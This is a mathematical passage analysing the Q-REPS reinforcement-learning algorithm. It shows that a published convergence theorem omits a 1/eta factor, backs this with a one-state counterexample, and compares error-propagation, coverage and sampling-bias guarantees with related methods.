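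where $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty and $f^*$ is the convex conjugate of $f$, the function that the dual puts in its place. The KL divergence leads to exponentials. The quadratic penalty $f(x)=\tfrac12(x-1)^2$ gives $f^*(y)=y+\tfrac12y^2$, and the second term becomes the average of $\mathcal T^\pi Q-Q$ plus its mean square divided by $2\lambda$.

When the reference is the occupancy measure of $\pi$ itself, the flow constraint implies that the average of $\mathcal T^\pi Q-Q$ and the starting value add up to the normalised return of $\pi$ for every $Q$. Minimising the objective over $Q$ is therefore the same as minimising the mean squared Bellman error. Bas-Serrano and colleagues object that standard MDP theory doesn't directly motivate the squared Bellman error. This calculation does motivate it for evaluating a fixed policy on its own data, but doesn't extend to the version they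 criticise, which has a maximum over actions.

The same family includes distribution correction estimation (DICE) methods, which learn from fixed datasets. *An Optimal Discriminator Weighted Imitation Perspective for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that their value losses need only recorded states, actions and next states, so the methods never evaluate an action missing from the data. It adds that several limitations have kept these methods from reaching their potential.

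*Proximal Point Imitation Learning* (Viano, Kamoutsi and colleagues, 2022) applied the duplicated program to learning from an expert's demonstrations when the costs are unknown. The Q-function is again the dual variable of the constraint $d=\mu$. Evaluation then becomes a single smooth, concave maximisation jointly over the Q-function and the costs, instead of the adversarial training common in imitation learning.

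Yu's method in *Bellman Error Minimization Via Linear Programming Normalization* (2019, first available online in 2026) has a similar name but a different basis. It addresses a firm that must accept or reject requests for limited capacity. A linear program that treats future demand as known gives an upper bound on the firm's revenue. Yu multiplies this bound by the output of a neural network and trains the product on the ordinary squared Bellman error. In four simulated cases, revenue was within 0.4% of a specialised benchmark. The linear program improves the form of the value function, but the loss is still the one Q-REPS was designed to replace.

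## How does optimisation error on that loss carry through to the policy?

Within a single round of Q-REPS, a small optimisation error guarantees a policy almost as good as the one from exact minimisation. Over many rounds, the guarantee is weaker than Bas-Serrano and colleagues state, because they omit a factor of $1/\eta$ when they sum over the rounds. A one-state example contradicts their printed theorem. A corrected version holds, but it requires much smaller optimisation errors and policies that keep trying the optimal actions.

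### The theorem and its assumptions

Q-REPS runs for $K$ rounds. In round $k$, it takes the current policy $\pi_{k-1}$ and its occupancy measure $d_{k-1}$ as references and approximately minimises the resulting loss $\mathcal G_k$. Let $\theta_k$ be the parameters it finds and $\theta_k^*$ the exact minimiser, so the optimisation error is $\varepsilon_k=\mathcal G_k(\theta_k)-\mathcal G_k(\theta_k^*)$. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, $R_k$ is the normalised return of the new policy $\pi_k$, and $R^*$ is the best possible normalised return. The theorem exists in two versions, and the sharper one is

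$$\sum_{k=1}^K (R^*-R_k)\;\le\;\tfrac1\alpha H(d^*\|d_0)+\tfrac1\eta D(d^*\|d_0)+\sum_{k=1}^K\Big[C\Big(\sqrt{8\eta}+\sqrt{\tfrac{8\alpha}{1-\gamma}}\Big)\sqrt{\varepsilon_k}+\varepsilon_k\Big].$$

As in the previous section, $D$ compares state-action distributions and $H$ compares only action probabilities, so the first two terms measure how far the starting policy is from the optimal one. If the starting policy chooses uniformly among four actions, $H$ is at most $\ln 4\approx1.39$.

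These two terms don't grow with $K$. If every round is exact, the average shortfall shrinks like $1/K$. The guarantee covers the average over rounds, so the algorithm returns a policy drawn at random from the $K$ it has produced. According to Bas-Serrano and colleagues, $1/K$ matched the best known rate for natural policy gradient, a closely related method. *Linear Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Log Linear Policies* has since proved a faster rate, with the error shrinking by a constant factor each round.

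One of the theorem's two assumptions is bounded concentrability, which means that for any two policies and any state, the discounted share of time one policy spends in that state is at most $C$ times the other's. In the machine example, the machine is running for $\tfrac13$ of the discounted time if the policy always operates it and $0.2$ of the time if the policy sells it at once, so $C=\tfrac53$.

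The other assumption is that the problem is a linear MDP, which means that known features $\varphi(s,a)$ determine both transitions and rewards linearly:

$$P(s'|s,a)=\varphi(s,a)\cdot m(s'),\qquad r(s,a)=\varphi(s,a)\cdot\vartheta.$$

Viano and colleagues use a version that is easier to picture. The features of a state-action pair are known probabilities over $m$ categories, and each category has its own unknown distribution over next states. The environment draws a category using these probabilities, then draws the next state from that category's distribution.

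This assumption ensures that $d$, the second copy of the occupancy measure, belongs to a real policy. It is restrictive when there are few features. For example, if transitions are deterministic and can lead to 1,000 different states, the transition matrix has rank 1,000, so the assumption requires at least 1,000 features. Any finite MDP satisfies it if each state-action pair has its own indicator feature. Bas-Serrano and colleagues argue that the theorem justifies using the loss with large neural networks, because the number of features doesn't appear in the bound.

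(In the main text, the left-hand side of the theorem reads $R_k-R^*$. That quantity is never positive, so the printed inequality would be trivially true. The proof bounds $R^*-R_k$.)

### The loss of return in one round

The proof starts with an exact identity for the optimisation error. Each set of parameters defines two distributions. One is the policy, proportional to $\pi_{k-1}e^{\alpha Q}$, and the other is the reweighted state-action distribution, proportional to $d_{k-1}e^{\eta b}$, where $b$ is the backup minus the estimate. Write $\pi_k^*$ and $\mu_k^*$ for the ideal distributions at the exact minimiser, and $\pi_k$ and $\tilde\mu_k$ for the realised ones. Let $d_k^*$ and $d_k$ be the occupancy measures of the two policies. Then

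$$\varepsilon_k=\frac{D(\mu_k^*\|\tilde\mu_k)}{\eta}+\frac{H(d_k^*\|d_k)}{\alpha}.$$

The proof takes the logarithm of each ratio between an ideal distribution and a realised one. Because all four distributions are exponentials, these logarithms are differences of Q-values, state values and normalising constants. The ideal distributions satisfy the flow and feature constraints, so after averaging, everything cancels except the difference between the two losses. The identity itself doesn't depend on the concentrability or linear-MDP assumptions.

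The one-state example with actions A and B from the previous section confirms it. With $\alpha=\eta=10$, both ideal distributions give A a probability of 62%. At the true Q-values, the realised policy gives A 73% and the reweighted distribution gives it 50%. The two KL divergences are 0.028 and 0.030. Dividing each by 10 and adding them gives 0.0058, which equals the optimisation error (rounded to 0.006 in the earlier table).

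Both terms in the identity are non-negative, so $H(d_k^*\|d_k)\le\alpha\varepsilon_k$. The next three steps convert this bound on action probabilities into a bound on return.

1. Different action probabilities also lead to different states. A share $1-\gamma$ of each occupancy measure comes from the common starting distribution, and the rest comes through the common transition probabilities, which can't increase a KL divergence. The divergence between the state distributions is therefore at most $\gamma D(d_k^*\|d_k)$. Adding the divergence between the policies gives $D(d_k^*\|d_k)\le\gamma D(d_k^*\|d_k)+H(d_k^*\|d_k)$, so $D(d_k^*\|d_k)\le H(d_k^*\|d_k)/(1-\gamma)$.
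2. Pinsker's inequality bounds the sum of absolute differences between two distributions by $\sqrt{2D}$. Therefore
$$\|d_k^*-d_k\|_1\le\sqrt{\frac{2\alpha\varepsilon_k}{1-\gamma}}.$$
3. The normalised return is the average reward under the occupancy measure. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, the loss of return can't exceed this distance.

With $\alpha=0.1$, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon_k=0.001$, the distance is at most $\sqrt{0.002}\approx0.045$. Compared with the ideal policy, the realised policy loses at most 0.045 in normalised return, or 0.45 in ordinary return, where the maximum is 10. Both bounds on the loss can be halved, because the differences between two distributions sum to zero. Because of the square root, the optimisation error must fall a hundredfold to reduce the bound on the distance tenfold.

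The other published version of the proof compares the policies state by state and has a full factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ outside the square root. It gives 0.071 for the same numbers, but it misstates Pinsker's inequality by a factor of two, and correcting this gives 0.14.

### Adding up the rounds

The one-round bound compares a policy with the ideal update for that round, which may itself be far from optimal. To reach the optimal policy, Bas-Serrano and colleagues use a standard argument for mirror descent, a family of methods that repeatedly improve an objective while penalising the distance from the last iterate. In each round,

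$$R^*-R_k\;\le\;\varepsilon_k+\|d_k^*-d_k\|_1+\frac1\alpha\Big[H(d^*\|d_{k-1})-H(d^*\|d_k)\Big]+\frac1\eta\Big[D(d^*\|d_{k-1})-D(d^*\|\tilde\mu_k)\Big].$$

(Their derivation contains two sign errors that cancel.) The two differences in brackets measure progress towards the optimal policy. When one sums over rounds, the $H$ terms cancel in pairs and leave only the starting distance. The $D$ terms would also cancel if each round began where the last one ended. But a round ends at the reweighted distribution $\tilde\mu_k$, and the next one begins at $d_k$, the occupancy measure of the policy that actually runs. Each round therefore leaves an extra term

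$$\frac{M_k}{\eta},\qquad M_k=D(d^*\|d_k)-D(d^*\|\tilde\mu_k).$$

Bas-Serrano and colleagues bound $M_k$ by $C\sqrt{2\alpha\varepsilon_k/(1-\gamma)}+C\sqrt{8\eta\varepsilon_k}$. They then insert this bound into the sum without dividing it by $\eta$. Both versions of the proof have this mistake. With the division restored, the contribution of each round is

$$\frac{C}{\eta}\sqrt{\frac{2\alpha\varepsilon_k}{1-\gamma}}+C\sqrt{\frac{8\varepsilon_k}{\eta}}.$$

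For $\alpha=\eta=0.1$, $\gamma=0.9$, $\varepsilon_k=0.001$ and $C=1$, these terms add up to 0.73 instead of 0.073. The normalised return is at most 1, so an error that can lower the return by at most 0.045 within one round leaves almost no guarantee over many rounds.

The one-state example shows that the missing factor makes the theorem itself false, not just its proof. Action A gives a reward of 1, action B gives 0.9, and $C=1$ because there is only one state. Suppose $\alpha=\eta=0.01$, the starting policy is uniform, and the minimiser returns equal Q-values for A and B in every round. The policy then never changes, so its normalised return stays at 0.95, which is 0.05 below the optimum.

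The optimisation error in each round is only about $6\times10^{-6}$. With regularisation this strong, even the exact minimiser would raise the probability of A only from 50% to 50.0125%, so the loss hardly changes if the algorithm misses that step. According to the printed theorem, the average shortfall must eventually fall to about 0.003, or 0.007 in the other version. The actual average shortfall is 0.05, all of which is accounted for by $M_k/\eta = 0.0005/0.01 = 0.05$.

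### A corrected bound

Restoring the factor of $1/\eta$ doesn't fully repair the theorem. To bound $M_k$, Bas-Serrano and colleagues replace the state-action distributions with their distributions over states. This step is valid only if $\tilde\mu_k$ and $d_k$ imply the same action probabilities in each state, which they generally don't when the minimisation is inexact. At the true Q-values in the earlier example, one distribution gives action A a probability of 50% and the other gives it 73%.

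The remedy is to measure coverage over state-action pairs. Let $C_a$ be the largest value of $d^*(s,a)/d_k(s,a)$ over all pairs and rounds. If every pair has its own feature, $\mu_k^*$ and $d_k^*$ are equal. Since $\log u\le u-1$, it follows that $M_k\le C_a\|\tilde\mu_k-d_k\|_1$, and two applications of Pinsker's inequality give

$$\sum_{k=1}^K(R^*-R_k)\le\tfrac1\alpha H(d^*\|d_0)+\tfrac1\eta D(d^*\|d_0)+\sum_{k=1}^K\Big[\Big(1+\frac{C_a}{\eta}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{2\alpha\varepsilon_k}{1-\gamma}}+C_a\sqrt{\frac{2\varepsilon_k}{\eta}}+\varepsilon_k\Big].$$

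The table applies each bound to the stuck policy, for two starting probabilities of A. It gives the limit of the average shortfall after many rounds.

| | A starts at 50% | A starts at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| True average shortfall | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Printed bound | 0.003 | 0.0002 |
| Factor $1/\eta$ restored, coverage of states only | 0.18 | 0.012 |
| Corrected bound, coverage of state-action pairs | 0.30 | 9.3 |

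In the second column, restoring only the factor still gives a bound below the true shortfall. The corrected bound holds in both cases, but a bound of 9.3 is useless because no shortfall can exceed 1. Action coverage is also much harder to achieve than state coverage. In the machine example, $C$ is only $\tfrac53$, but $C_a$ is infinite if any round produces a policy that always sells, because that policy never operates the machine.

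The correction also changes how to choose the regularisation. In the printed theorem, strong regularisation (small $\alpha$ and $\eta$) makes the policy less sensitive to optimisation errors, but in the corrected bound a small $\eta$ makes it more sensitive. Reducing $\alpha$ still lowers the sensitivity, but it requires more rounds because the starting term $H/\alpha$ grows. With $\alpha=\eta=1$, $\gamma=0.9$ and $C_a=10$, keeping the error terms below 0.05 requires an optimisation error below about $6\times10^{-7}$ in every round.

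This matters for the sample-based guarantee in the same paper, where Bas-Serrano and colleagues conclude that the shortfall shrinks like $1/\sqrt K$ with $K$ sampled transitions per round. Their argument relies on the sampled loss having a bias of order $\eta$, which a small $\eta$ reduces. In the printed theorem, the resulting term is proportional to $\sqrt{\eta\varepsilon_k}$ and vanishes with $\eta$. In the corrected theorem, it is proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon_k/\eta}$, which doesn't vanish when $\varepsilon_k$ is of order $\eta$, so the conclusion doesn't follow from the corrected bound.

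The one-round result is unaffected, because it doesn't involve $M_k$. The error-free rate of $1/K$ also still holds when every pair has its own feature, because exact minimisation makes $\tilde\mu_k$ equal to $d_k$ and so $M_k$ is zero. When pairs share features, $\mu_k^*$ and $d_k^*$ are only required to have the same feature averages. The proof of the $1/K$ rate then works if the next round uses $\mu_k^*$ as its reference, but it doesn't cover algorithms that take their reference from transitions recorded under the new policy, such as the practical version of Q-REPS.

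### The closest published correction

The official proceedings page for Bas-Serrano and colleagues lists no erratum. The nearest thing to a correction is a 2022 theorem by Viano and colleagues, whose co-author Gergely Neu also co-wrote the Q-REPS paper. It concerns their imitation-learning method, which uses nearly the same loss and proof strategy. In their bound on the average shortfall, the multiplier of $\sqrt{\varepsilon_k}$ is

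$$\frac{1}{\kappa\eta}\Big(\sqrt{\frac{2\alpha}{1-\gamma}}+\sqrt{8\eta}\Big)+\sqrt{\frac{18\alpha}{1-\gamma}},$$

which contains the factor of $1/\eta$ that the earlier theorem lacks. Viano and colleagues also apply the KL penalty to the feature averages instead of the full state-action distribution. The ideal $\mu$ and $d$ have the same feature averages, so exact rounds now join up even when pairs share features.

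$\kappa$ replaces the concentrability coefficient. It is a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of $\mathbb E[\varphi(s,a)\varphi(s,a)^\top]$ under every policy the algorithm produces. A small eigenvalue means that some combination of features barely varies in the data. With one indicator feature per state-action pair, the smallest eigenvalue is the probability of the rarest pair, so this condition does cover actions.

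This condition is demanding. Viano and colleagues point out that their bound does not depend directly on the number of features $m$, but it does depend on $m$ through $\kappa$. Their features are probabilities, so the eigenvalues sum to at most 1 and $\kappa$ can't exceed $1/m$. For 100 features, $1/\kappa$ is at least 100. With $\alpha=\eta=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the multiplier is then at least 743, and keeping this part of the bound below 0.05 requires an optimisation error below about $5\times10^{-9}$.

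With indicator features, the condition also conflicts with the algorithm's aim. If the policies converge to a deterministic optimal policy, the probabilities of all other actions approach zero, and so does $\kappa$. $C_a$ doesn't have this problem, since it only requires the policies to keep visiting the state-action pairs that the optimal policy visits.

To reach a shortfall of $\epsilon$, apart from the error in estimating the expert's behaviour, Viano and colleagues use about $1/\epsilon$ rounds of $1/\epsilon^4$ gradient steps each, or about $1/\epsilon^5$ transitions in total. Halving $\epsilon$ therefore takes about 32 times as much data. Each round needs $1/\epsilon^4$ steps because the optimisation error shrinks like the inverse square root of the number of gradient steps, and the policy bound depends on the square root of that error. They add that their techniques would improve the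 best known rate for REPS in small problems and extend its guarantees to linear MDPs.

### From the gradient to the policy in REPS

Pacchiano and colleagues asked the same question about REPS, the older algorithm that learns only a state-value function $V$. Convex duality links the optimal value function to the optimal policy, but gradient methods stop before they reach the exact minimum, and a nearly optimal value function need not give a nearly optimal policy.

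They use the size of the gradient. Each $V$ defines a distribution $\mu_V$ proportional to $\mu_0e^{\eta b_V}$, from which one reads off a policy $\pi_V$. The derivative of the loss with respect to $V(s)$ is

$$(1-\gamma)\nu_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s|s',a')\,\mu_V(s',a')-\sum_a\mu_V(s,a),$$

which is the flow into state $s$ minus the share of time that $\mu_V$ assigns to it. If the gradient is zero, $\mu_V$ satisfies the flow constraint and is a genuine occupancy measure. The link between a small gradient and a good policy then has three steps.

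1. The loss at $V$ equals the penalised return of $\mu_V$ plus the sum of $V(s)$ times the gradient entries. By duality, the loss is never below the best penalised return. So $\mu_V$ falls short of the best by at most $\max|V|$ times the sum of the absolute gradient entries, written $\|\nabla\|_1$.
2. The policy $\pi_V$ has its own occupancy measure, which differs from $\mu_V$ because the flow doesn't quite balance. Each imbalance carries forward through later steps, and the total difference is at most $\|\nabla\|_1/(1-\gamma)$.
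3. This difference changes both the return and the penalty, and a constant $c$ accounts for the penalty.

The result is that $\pi_V$ falls short of the best penalised return by at most

$$\|\nabla\|_1\Big(\frac{1+c}{1-\gamma}+\max|V|\Big),\qquad c=\frac1\eta\Big(1+\log\frac{1}{d_{\min}^3\,\mu_{\min}}\Big).$$

Here $\mu_{\min}$ is the smallest probability of any state-action pair under the reference distribution, and $d_{\min}$ is the smallest share of time that any policy spends in any state. Both must be positive, but they affect $c$ only through a logarithm. With 30 states, 4 actions, a uniform reference, $\eta=10$, $\gamma=0.9$ and $d_{\min}=0.01$, $c$ is about 2.0. If $d_{\min}$ falls to one in a million, $c$ rises only to 4.7. But in Q-REPS, the coverage coefficient multiplies the error directly.

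In this example, Pacchiano and colleagues' bound on the optimal values is about 24, and their algorithm keeps $V$ within that bound. A gradient of size 0.001 therefore guarantees that the policy's penalised return is within about 0.054 of the best.

They use the smoothness of the loss to turn optimisation error into gradient size. If the gradient changes at a rate of at most $L$, an optimisation error of $\varepsilon$ implies $\|\nabla\|_1\le\sqrt{2L\varepsilon}$. Their value of $L$ is $(|\mathcal S|+1)\eta$, where $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of states. This is larger than necessary. Changing every $V(s)$ by at most 1 changes each $b_V$ by at most $1+\gamma$, so $L=(1+\gamma)^2\eta$ is enough. In the example, guaranteeing a gradient of at most 0.001 through this bound requires an optimisation error below $1.6\times10^{-9}$ with their constant and below $1.4\times10^{-8}$ with the smaller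 one. The policy's shortfall depends on the square root of the optimisation error, as it does in Q-REPS.

### The rates for a single regularised problem

Pacchiano and colleagues solve one regularised problem with a fixed reference distribution, so they can approach the optimal policy only by weakening the regularisation penalty, which makes the optimisation harder. Q-REPS instead moves its reference after every round to approach the optimal policy.

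With exact gradients, accelerated gradient descent reduces the optimisation error like $1/T^2$ after $T$ steps, so the gradient and the policy's shortfall shrink like $1/T$. A policy within $\epsilon$ of the best penalised return therefore takes about $1/\epsilon$ steps. To be within $\epsilon$ of the best return without the penalty, $\eta$ must grow like $1/\epsilon$, and the number of steps rises to about $1/\epsilon^2$. (Their printed choice of $\eta$ divides by a logarithm that should multiply it, but this doesn't affect the power of $\epsilon$.)

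With sampled transitions, the algorithm estimates the Bellman error of each state-action pair from data and inserts the estimates into the exponential. This biases the gradient, though the bias shrinks with more samples. With $N$ samples, the optimisation error shrinks only like $1/\sqrt N$, so the gradient shrinks like $N^{-1/4}$. Reaching a penalised shortfall of $\epsilon$ takes about $1/\epsilon^4$ samples. Since the error bounds also grow in proportion to $\eta$, weakening the penalty multiplies this by another $1/\epsilon^4$, for a total of $1/\epsilon^8$.

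Halving the target error $\epsilon$ multiplies the bound on steps by 4 with exact gradients, and the bound on samples by 256 without them. The sample bound also contains a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^8$. For $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the product of this factor and $1/\epsilon^8$ is $10^{16}$. These are upper bounds, and Pacchiano and colleagues leave open whether faster rates are possible. They note that earlier saddle-point methods, which optimise occupancy measures and value functions together, need only about $1/\epsilon$ steps when the transitions are known.

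They also leave the repeated use of REPS to future work. Their gradient argument does help with the repeated rounds of Q-REPS, though. With one feature per pair, the gradient of the logistic Bellman error measures how far $\tilde\mu_k$ is from satisfying its constraints, and the same reasoning as in step 2 gives

$$\|\tilde\mu_k-d_k\|_1\le\frac{\|\nabla\mathcal G_k(\theta_k)\|_1}{1-\gamma}.$$

The extra term $M_k/\eta$ is then at most $C_a\|\nabla\mathcal G_k(\theta_k)\|_1/(\eta(1-\gamma))$, so the gradient has to be small compared with $\eta$ for this bound to be small. For the stuck policy with A at 50%, the gradient is only 0.0005, but that is still a twentieth of $\eta$.

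### Assumptions compared with classical error propagation

The guarantees differ in what the features must represent and which parts of the environment the policies or data must cover:

| | Representation | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted Q-iteration, classical bound | The function class contains every backup, at least approximately | One dataset covers the pairs that any sequence of policies reaches |
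| Q-REPS, as Bas-Serrano and colleagues state it | Linear MDP | Any two policies visit each state in similar proportions |
| Q-REPS, corrected above | One feature per pair | Every policy produced visits the optimal policy's pairs |
| Viano and colleagues | Linear MDP | Every policy produced varies all combinations of features |
| Pacchiano and colleagues | One value per state | The reference covers every pair, and every policy visits every state |

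None of the return-based guarantees has a weaker representation assumption than the classical one. In a linear MDP, linear functions satisfy the completeness condition for fitted Q-iteration. But completeness can also hold when the MDP isn't linear, because it only restricts the Bellman backups of functions in the class.

The coverage assumptions differ more. Fitted Q-iteration can learn from a fixed dataset, so broad data collected once can serve every round. Q-REPS collects new transitions with each policy, so its coverage depends on the policies it produces. If an early policy almost stops trying an action that the optimal policy needs, $C_a$ becomes very large. Bas-Serrano and colleagues concede that their assumption is rarely verified in practice and call relaxing it one of the main open problems.

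The corrected bound scales better with the horizon. In normalised return, the classical multiplier on the square root of the optimisation error is $2\gamma C/(1-\gamma)$, which is 1,980 for a discount factor of 0.99 and a coverage coefficient of 10. The corrected multiplier for Q-REPS with $\alpha=\eta=1$ and $C_a=10$ is about 170. But the two optimisation errors have different units, because the classical error is a squared difference between values that can reach 100, while the Q-REPS error is on the scale of a single reward. The coverage coefficients are also defined differently, so the ratio of the multipliers doesn't show which algorithm needs more accurate optimisation.

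The classical analysis of modified policy iteration also allows for errors in choosing the policy, but Bas-Serrano et al. and Viano et al. assume that the algorithm computes the softmax policy exactly. This is easy with a few discrete actions, but with continuous actions it requires an integral over all actions. For their robot-control experiments, Viano et al. therefore approximated the policy update with the actor-critic algorithm SAC, and their theorem doesn't cover the resulting error.

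## Can that optimisation error be measured from samples?

The optimisation error can be measured only partly from samples. Recorded transitions show how well an algorithm has minimised the loss on those transitions, but the guarantees for Q-REPS depend on the true loss, which contains an expectation over next states and has an unknown minimum. Convex duality gives an upper bound on the optimisation error that doesn't require this minimum, but the simplest version of the bound is loose while the policy can still improve. Neither Bas-Serrano and colleagues nor Viano and colleagues tested whether a smaller optimisation error is associated with a higher return.

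### The bias of the sampled loss

With $N$ recorded transitions, the natural estimate of the logistic Bellman error uses each observed next state in place of the expectation:

$$\hat{\mathcal G}(\theta)=\frac1\eta\log\Big(\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N e^{\eta\hat b_n}\Big)+(1-\gamma)\sum_s\nu_0(s)V_\theta(s),\qquad \hat b_n=r_n+\gamma V_\theta(s'_n)-Q_\theta(s_n,a_n).$$

The average of $\hat b_n$ over next states is the correct $b_\theta(s,a)$, but the loss averages exponentials. Since the exponential function curves upwards, Jensen's inequality gives

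$$\mathbb E\big[e^{\eta\hat b}\,\big|\,s,a\big]\;\ge\;e^{\eta b_\theta(s,a)}.$$

With plenty of data, the sampled loss is therefore too high. In a small batch, the logarithm lowers the average because it is concave, but this effect disappears as $N$ grows.

The appendix of *Logistic Q-Learning* states Jensen's inequality in the wrong direction. The theorem it supports, which bounds the absolute difference between the two losses, still holds because the same argument works with the two sides exchanged. Viano and colleagues use the correct direction in a similar proof.

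In the machine example, the correct value for operating is 5. If $V$ is also 5 while the machine runs, the sampled error $\hat b$ is 2 when the machine keeps running and −2 when it stops, so the true error is 0. The exponential average of these two numbers gives an apparent error of 1.33 at $\eta=1$ and 0.20 at $\eta=0.1$. For small $\eta$, the apparent error is roughly $\tfrac{\eta}{2}\gamma^2\mathrm{Var}(V(s'))$, which is the double-sampling term from the first section multiplied by $\eta/2$.

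With unlimited data, minimising the sampled loss is the same as minimising the exact loss with every backup replaced by $\tfrac1\eta\log\mathbb E\big[e^{\eta(r+\gamma V(s'))}\big]$. This replacement overvalues actions with uncertain outcomes. Suppose the machine sells for 5.5 instead of 4. Selling is then optimal, because operating once and selling later is worth only $3+0.4\times5.5=5.2$. With $\eta=1$, the sampled loss assigns operating a value of 6.7, so operating looks better than selling. With $\eta=0.1$, that value drops to 5.44, which is below 5.5, so the order is correct.

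Bas-Serrano and colleagues showed the effect in a problem with two states. In the first state, staying gives a reward of 1 per step, while going gives a reward of 6 and leads to the second state. Each step there gives a reward of −3 and has a 50% chance of leading back to the first. The rewards from a round trip add up to zero on average, so staying is better. With a large $\eta$, Q-REPS trained on the sampled loss learned to go, and larger batches didn't help. It learned to stay when $\eta$ was small enough, and a version that minimised the exact loss did not have this bias.

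### Does the sample guarantee hold?

Bas-Serrano and colleagues bound the bias in their Theorem 2. Suppose all Q-values have absolute value at most $B'$, let $B=1+(1+\gamma)B'$, and choose $\eta$ so that $\eta B\le1$. With $m$ features and $N$ independent transitions, the following holds for all allowed parameters at once with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$\big|\hat{\mathcal G}(\theta)-\mathcal G(\theta)\big|\;\le\;8\eta B^2+56\sqrt{\frac{m\log\big((1+4BN)/\delta\big)}{N}}.$$

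The first term bounds the bias, and more data doesn't reduce it. The second is the sampling error. The constants are large. With 10 features, $\gamma=0.9$, Q-values up to 10 and 95% confidence, $B$ is 20, and the sampling term is still about 0.8 after a million transitions, when the largest possible normalised return is 1. Reducing the sampling term to 0.01 takes nearly 10 billion transitions.

The condition on the Q-values is another gap, because Bas-Serrano and colleagues couldn't prove that the minimisers stay bounded. Their experiments suggested a bound that doesn't depend on $\eta$, and Viano and colleagues later stated such a bound for their version of the loss, $(1+|\log\kappa|)/(1-\gamma)$, where $\kappa$ is the eigenvalue bound from the previous section. The bound that Pacchiano and colleagues gave for REPS wouldn't be enough, because it grows like $1/\eta$ and can't guarantee $\eta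 B\le1$ for any $\eta$.

If the algorithm minimises $\hat{\mathcal G}$ exactly, its optimisation error on the true loss is at most twice the bound above, or $16\eta B^2$ plus twice the sampling term. This is because its parameters have a sampled loss no higher than the true minimiser's, and each of those two sampled losses differs from its true value by at most the bound.

Corollary 1 inserts this into the printed guarantee for repeated rounds. Setting $\eta$ proportional to $1/\sqrt K$ balances the bias against the starting distance, which contributes a term proportional to $1/(\eta K)$, and gives the $1/\sqrt K$ rate mentioned in the previous section. With $K$ transitions in each round, the total is $K^2$, so a shortfall of $\epsilon$ takes

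$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{\big((B^2+\tfrac1{1-\gamma})\,m\,C\,D(d^*\|d_0)\big)^2}{\epsilon^4}\right)$$

transitions, where $\tilde O$ hides logarithms. Halving $\epsilon$ takes about 16 times as much data.

This conclusion doesn't follow from the corrected guarantee, as noted in the previous section. With $\varepsilon_k=16\eta B^2$, one term of that guarantee is about $5.7\,C_aB$ for every $\eta$. Since $C_a$ and $B$ are both at least 1, that term is always greater than 1, and the bound is uninformative because no shortfall can exceed 1.

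The rate in the corollary may still be right. With unlimited data, the sampled loss only inflates each backup by an amount roughly proportional to $\eta$, and in the two-state problem a small $\eta$ led to the optimal policy. But a proof would need a sharper analysis of how errors carry over between rounds, and Viano and colleagues describe using the sampled loss in repeated rounds as an open question.

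They do give a guarantee for a single round on a fixed dataset, with an expert's state-action distribution as the reference. There is no next round with a different starting point, so the troublesome division by $\eta$ doesn't arise. If the expert is nearly optimal, a small $\eta$ does little harm, because the best policy is close to the reference.

### Ways to remove the bias

The alternative is to average over next states before taking the exponential. In the machine example at $\eta=1$, averaging the outcomes of 100 operations first reduces the typical bias from 1.33 to about 0.02. Pacchiano and colleagues average separately for each state-action pair. Viano and colleagues use ridge regression on the features, so that similar pairs share data. The optimisation error can then shrink with more data at a fixed $\eta$, which is how Viano and colleagues obtain their rate of $1/\epsilon^5$.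 They note that controlling the bias is hard outside linear MDPs.

The gradient is another measure of progress. Its target value is zero, so using it doesn't require knowing the minimum, but estimating it reliably can take an enormous amount of data. In the previous section's example with 30 states and 4 actions, Pacchiano and colleagues' guarantee requires about $10^{21}$ transitions to limit the bias of the estimated gradient to 0.001.

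With a simulator, one can draw fresh next states for the recorded pairs. Bas-Serrano and colleagues propose using a fresh next state in the parameter update, but that isn't enough if the exponential of the transition's recorded error still determines its weight in the loss. For the machine at $\eta=1$, the recorded errors of 2 and −2 have an average weight of 3.76, while the true error of 0 has a weight of 1. The fresh draws must also be used to calculate the weights, and they must enter that calculation gradually enough for their noise to average out before the exponential is applied.

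### An upper bound from duality

The minimum of the logistic Bellman error equals the best penalised return, so the penalised return of any policy is a lower bound on it. The simplest choice is the current policy $\pi_{k-1}$. Its own occupancy measure is the reference, so both penalties are zero and its penalised return is just its normalised return $R_{k-1}$. Therefore

$$\varepsilon_k\;\le\;\mathcal G_k(\theta_k)-R_{k-1}.$$

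This holds with any features and doesn't require a linear MDP. The return can be estimated by running the policy.

The bound exceeds the true optimisation error by $\min\mathcal G_k-R_{k-1}$, the largest penalised improvement still available in that round. This excess is positive if a better policy exists and the current policy has some chance of taking every action the better one takes, because a small step towards the better policy raises the return in proportion to the step, while the penalties grow only with its square. The excess is never larger than the current policy's regret, so the bound becomes tight as the policy approaches the optimum.

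A second bound subtracts the two penalties of the new policy $\pi_k$ from that policy's return. With one feature per state-action pair, this bound is exact at the minimiser. The table compares the two bounds in the one-state example with a uniform reference and $\alpha=\eta=10$.

| Estimate for A and B | True optimisation error | Bound from the current policy | Bound from the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
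| 10 and 9.95 (a minimiser) | 0 | 0.006 | 0 |
| 10 and 9.9 (true values) | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.011 |
| 10 and 9 | 0.805 | 0.811 | 0.900 |

The new policy's bound is harder to compute when there are many states, because one penalty depends on the divergence between two state-action distributions that are known only through samples. The previous section showed that this divergence is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the divergence between the action probabilities, which are known. Replacing the divergence with that upper limit keeps the bound valid but loosens it. At $\gamma=0.9$, the bound for the minimiser rises from 0 to 0.027, which is worse than the simpler bound.

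Both bounds still contain the true loss. With enough data, the sampled loss can safely replace it, because the sampled loss's bias only raises the bound. The transitions should be new, since the parameters have already been fitted to the training batch. Even with new transitions, a few rare ones can dominate an average of exponentials. Suppose one transition in 10,000 has $\eta\hat b=10$ and all others have zero. The first term of the sampled loss should be about $1.16/\eta$, but a batch of 1,000 transitions has a 90% chance of missing the rare one and giving zero.

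A small bound also doesn't show that the policy is good. The stuck policy in the previous section has a regret of 0.05, but the current policy's bound for it is 0.0000125, 4,000 times smaller.

### A game between a learner and a sampler

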